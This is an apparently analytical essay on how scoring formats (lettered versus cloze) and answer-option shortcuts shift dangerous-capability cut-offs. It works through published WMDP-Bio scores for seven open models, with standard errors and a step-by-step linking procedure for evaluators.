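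The difficulty remains with more flexible curves. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) links AI benchmarks by fitting a rising curve to each one, so that every score corresponds to a level of ability. Rising curves force all the benchmarks to rank the models in the same order, so the paper includes an optional correction for models that do unusually well or badly on a particular test, but this helps only if we already know how the model departs from the usual order.

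The slope of the line relating two sets of scores also matters, and it depends on the scale. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared six models' scores on MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 in log-odds, close to the 1 that a constant shift would produce, but 1.31 in percentage points. An evaluator who assumed a constant shift in percentage points would therefore move a cut-off too far or not far enough, unless the cut-off was near the models' average score.

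Even a link that works well on average can fail at a particular cut-off. Center for Assessment's *A Matter of Indifference* describes two forms of a school test with practically the same average score. The percentage of students classified as proficient is the same on both forms if the cut-off is 198, 199 or 201, but differs by 5 points if it is 200. This can happen when more students score exactly 199 on one form and more score exactly 200 on the other.

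### The WMDP-Bio benchmark

Published scores on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, let us try these calculations on real models. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 four-option questions. Academics and technical consultants wrote them about knowledge that is close to hazardous information, such as the basics someone would need to learn first (Li, Pan and colleagues, *The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). At least two experts from different organizations checked each question, and the team removed any that seemed too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues used lettered scoring, taking as the model's answer whichever of A, B, C and D it rated highest.

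The right answer can often be guessed from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model that guesses this way can therefore reach a cut-off while knowing fewer of the answers than one that guesses at random. Suppose a model knows some of the answers and handles the rest in one of three ways, and that the longest option is also right 46% of the time on the questions it doesn't know.

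| What the model does when it doesn't know | Share it must know to score 65% |
|---|---|
| Chooses the longest option | 35% |
| Guesses at random | 53% |
| Gets no marks, because it has no options to choose from | 65% |

The same score could therefore come from a model that knows about a third of the material or from one that knows about two-thirds.

O'Brien and colleagues' set of 868 shortcut-resistant questions excludes 405 that three larger models all answered correctly when shown only the answer options. Each model picked the right option between 50% and 55% of the time. All three would have been right on about 20 questions if they had guessed at random, and on about 180 if their successes had been unrelated. The models evidently picked up many of the same clues. Memory of the published answers is a less likely explanation, because one of the three, Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported training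 cut-off three months before WMDP came out.

The cloze set leaves out a different 197 questions, which OpenAI's o3 classified as unanswerable without the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues scored the remaining 1,076 by length-normalized log-probability.

### Seven open models

O'Brien and colleagues tested their own unfiltered model and six other open models in all three ways. Scores of 65% or higher are in bold. xAI published 65% as an example value in a draft but never adopted it as a cut-off.

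| | All 1,273 questions, lettered | 868 shortcut-resistant questions, lettered | 1,076 questions, cloze | Drop from all questions to cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | **72.43** | 64.63 | 46.28 | 26.15 |
| Tulu-3 8B | **69.60** | 61.41 | 49.81 | 19.79 |
| OLMo-2 7B | **67.32** | 58.29 | 42.94 | 24.38 |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | **66.38** | 56.45 | 45.35 | 21.03 |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 63.86 | 53.69 | 38.10 | 25.76 |
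| Gemma-3 4B | 61.04 | 52.42 | 36.15 | 24.89 |
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model | 52.79 | 43.20 | 36.34 | 16.45 |

Four models reach the cut-off on the full test, none on the shortcut-resistant questions and none under cloze scoring.

The three columns also differ at cut-offs other than 65%. With the human baseline of 61% from the Grok card as the cut-off, six, two and none of the models would reach it. With a cut-off of 50%, seven, six and none would. With a cut-off above 73% or below 36%, each model would fall on the same side in all three columns.

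Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score of 64.63% on the shortcut-resistant questions is too close to 65% to count as a clear result. Its standard error is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6463 \times 0.3537}{868}} \approx 1.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

This score is less than a quarter of a standard error below the 65% cut-off. The model answered 561 questions correctly and would have reached the cut-off with four more. On this evidence alone, there is about a 41% chance that it would score above 65% on a very large set of similar questions. The cloze score, by contrast, is more than 18 points below the cut-off and has a standard error of 1.5 points, so sampling error can't explain why it falls short.

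### Separating the format from the questions

The first two columns of scores both use lettered scoring, so the difference between them comes entirely from the questions. Some of the difference reflects the loss of shortcuts, and some may arise because questions that three models can answer from the options alone tend to be easy for other reasons too.

Between the full test and the cloze test, both the format and the questions changed. O'Brien and colleagues don't report lettered scores on the 1,076 cloze questions, but the published figures put a limit on them. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 922 of the 1,273 questions correctly. At worst, it had been right on all 197 of the removed questions, which would leave 725 correct answers:

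$$\frac{922 - 197}{1{,}273 - 197} = \frac{725}{1{,}076} \approx 67.4\%$$

Its lettered score on the cloze questions must therefore be at least 67.4%. Its cloze score on the same questions was 46.3%, so at least 21 points of the 26-point drop come from the change of scoring. The selection of questions can explain at most 5 points. The same calculation for every model gives these limits:

| | Lowest possible lettered score on the 1,076 questions | Cloze score | Smallest possible loss from the format |
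|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 67.38 | 46.28 | 21.10 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 64.03 | 49.81 | 14.22 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 61.34 | 42.94 | 18.40 |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 60.22 | 45.35 | 14.87 |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 57.25 | 38.10 | 19.15 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 53.90 | 36.15 | 17.75 |
| Unfiltered model | 44.14 | 36.34 | 7.80 |

The true losses are probably larger than these minimums. If the 197 removed questions were about as hard as the others, the format would account for nearly the whole drop.

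The limit also shows that the change of format alone took Llama 3.1 8B Instruct below the cut-off, because its lettered score on the cloze questions must be above 65% however it did on the removed questions. The other three models that reached 65% on the full test could in principle have fallen below it because of the selection of questions. For that to happen, Tulu-3 8B would have needed to answer 187 (95%) of the removed questions correctly, which is implausible. OLMo-2 7B Instruct would have needed only 146 (74%), which is not far above its average of 66%. Running the lettered test on the 1,076 cloze questions would show whether the selection mattered, and anyone can do this because all seven models are public.

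### Linking the cut-off for these models

Linear linking converts the 65% cut-off on the full lettered test to about 42.3% on the cloze test. The same four models score above the cut-off on both tests, and the other three score below it. Each model also stays on the same side when its cloze cut-off is calculated from the other six models.

This is encouraging but shows little about how precise the link is. None of the models has a cloze score between 38.1% and 42.9%, so any cut-off in that gap would have given the same verdicts. A regression on the seven models estimates, with 95% confidence, that models scoring 65% by letter have an average cloze score between about 39% and 46%. The range for a single new model is much wider, from about 33% to 51%. A new model with a lettered score at the cut-off could therefore score well above or below 42.3% under cloze scoring.

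The seven models also have only four independent starting points, because the two OLMo models share a base model, the two Gemma models share another, and Tulu-3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are both built on Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 2.8 points higher than Tulu-3 8B on the full test but 3.5 points lower under cloze scoring. Chance might explain this reversal, but if it is real, no rising curve relating the two scores could fit both models.

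### A procedure for evaluators

An evaluator who wants to change the scoring of a test, or to use someone else's cut-off with a different format, could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the scoring convention for which the cut-off was set. If nobody recorded it, the cut-off has no clear meaning, and the evaluator needs a new one.
2. Measure the model's distance from the cut-off. If the distance is larger than any plausible format shift plus two standard errors, the verdict is safe and the evaluator can stop.
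3. Otherwise, run the model in both formats on the same questions. Leave out any question that doesn't work in both.
4. If the model can take the test in the original format, use that score for the verdict. The other score shows how much the verdict depends on the format.
5. If it can't, link the cut-off using other models that can take both formats. Choose them from many families, with scores on both sides of the cut-off.
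6. Leave out one family at a time and recalculate the link. Use Millsap and Kwok's four figures to estimate how many dangerous models the new cut-off would miss and how many harmless ones it would flag.
7. Report a verdict of above, below or undecided, and rely on other evidence if it is undecided.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses the approach in step 5 to put different sets of questions on one scale. The models serve as "common persons", the term in educational testing for people who take both versions of a test. The study calibrated its scales with 3,467 to 4,680 models per benchmark. Linking two formats takes far fewer models, but every model must have answered in both formats.

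Costa's calculations suggest that a study with six or seven shared models could reliably detect a slope only if it differed by about 25% or more from that of a constant shift. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 23 to 31 models, if their scores were as spread out and as noisy as those in his comparisons. For WMDP-Bio, the scatter among the seven models suggests that estimating the average cloze cut-off to within a point would take about 40. More models would not reduce the variation from one model to another, so the range for a new model would still be wide.

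Running 40 models on the 1,076 questions in both formats would take little computing. O'Brien and colleagues' cloze scoring takes four model calls per question, one for each option, and lettered scoring takes one, so the total would be about 215,000 short calls. Access is a bigger obstacle, because cloze scoring is rarely possible for closed models. For those models, the evaluator would have to link lettered scores to written answers instead, and pay for grading.

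Human experts have no cloze score, because people can choose a letter or write an answer but don't produce a probability for the text of every option. A cloze cut-off based on expert performance therefore has to come from the relationship between models' cloze scores and their scores in the format the experts used, and nobody can check that this relationship holds for people.

Better precision near the cut-off is expensive. WMDP's 3,668 questions cost more than $200,000 to develop, or about $55 each. Halving the standard error on the shortcut-resistant set would take four times as many questions, and the additional 2,604 would cost roughly $140,000. If Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's true score is 64.63%, an evaluator would need about 67,000 questions, more than 50 times as many as WMDP-Bio contains, to put it two standard errors below 65%.
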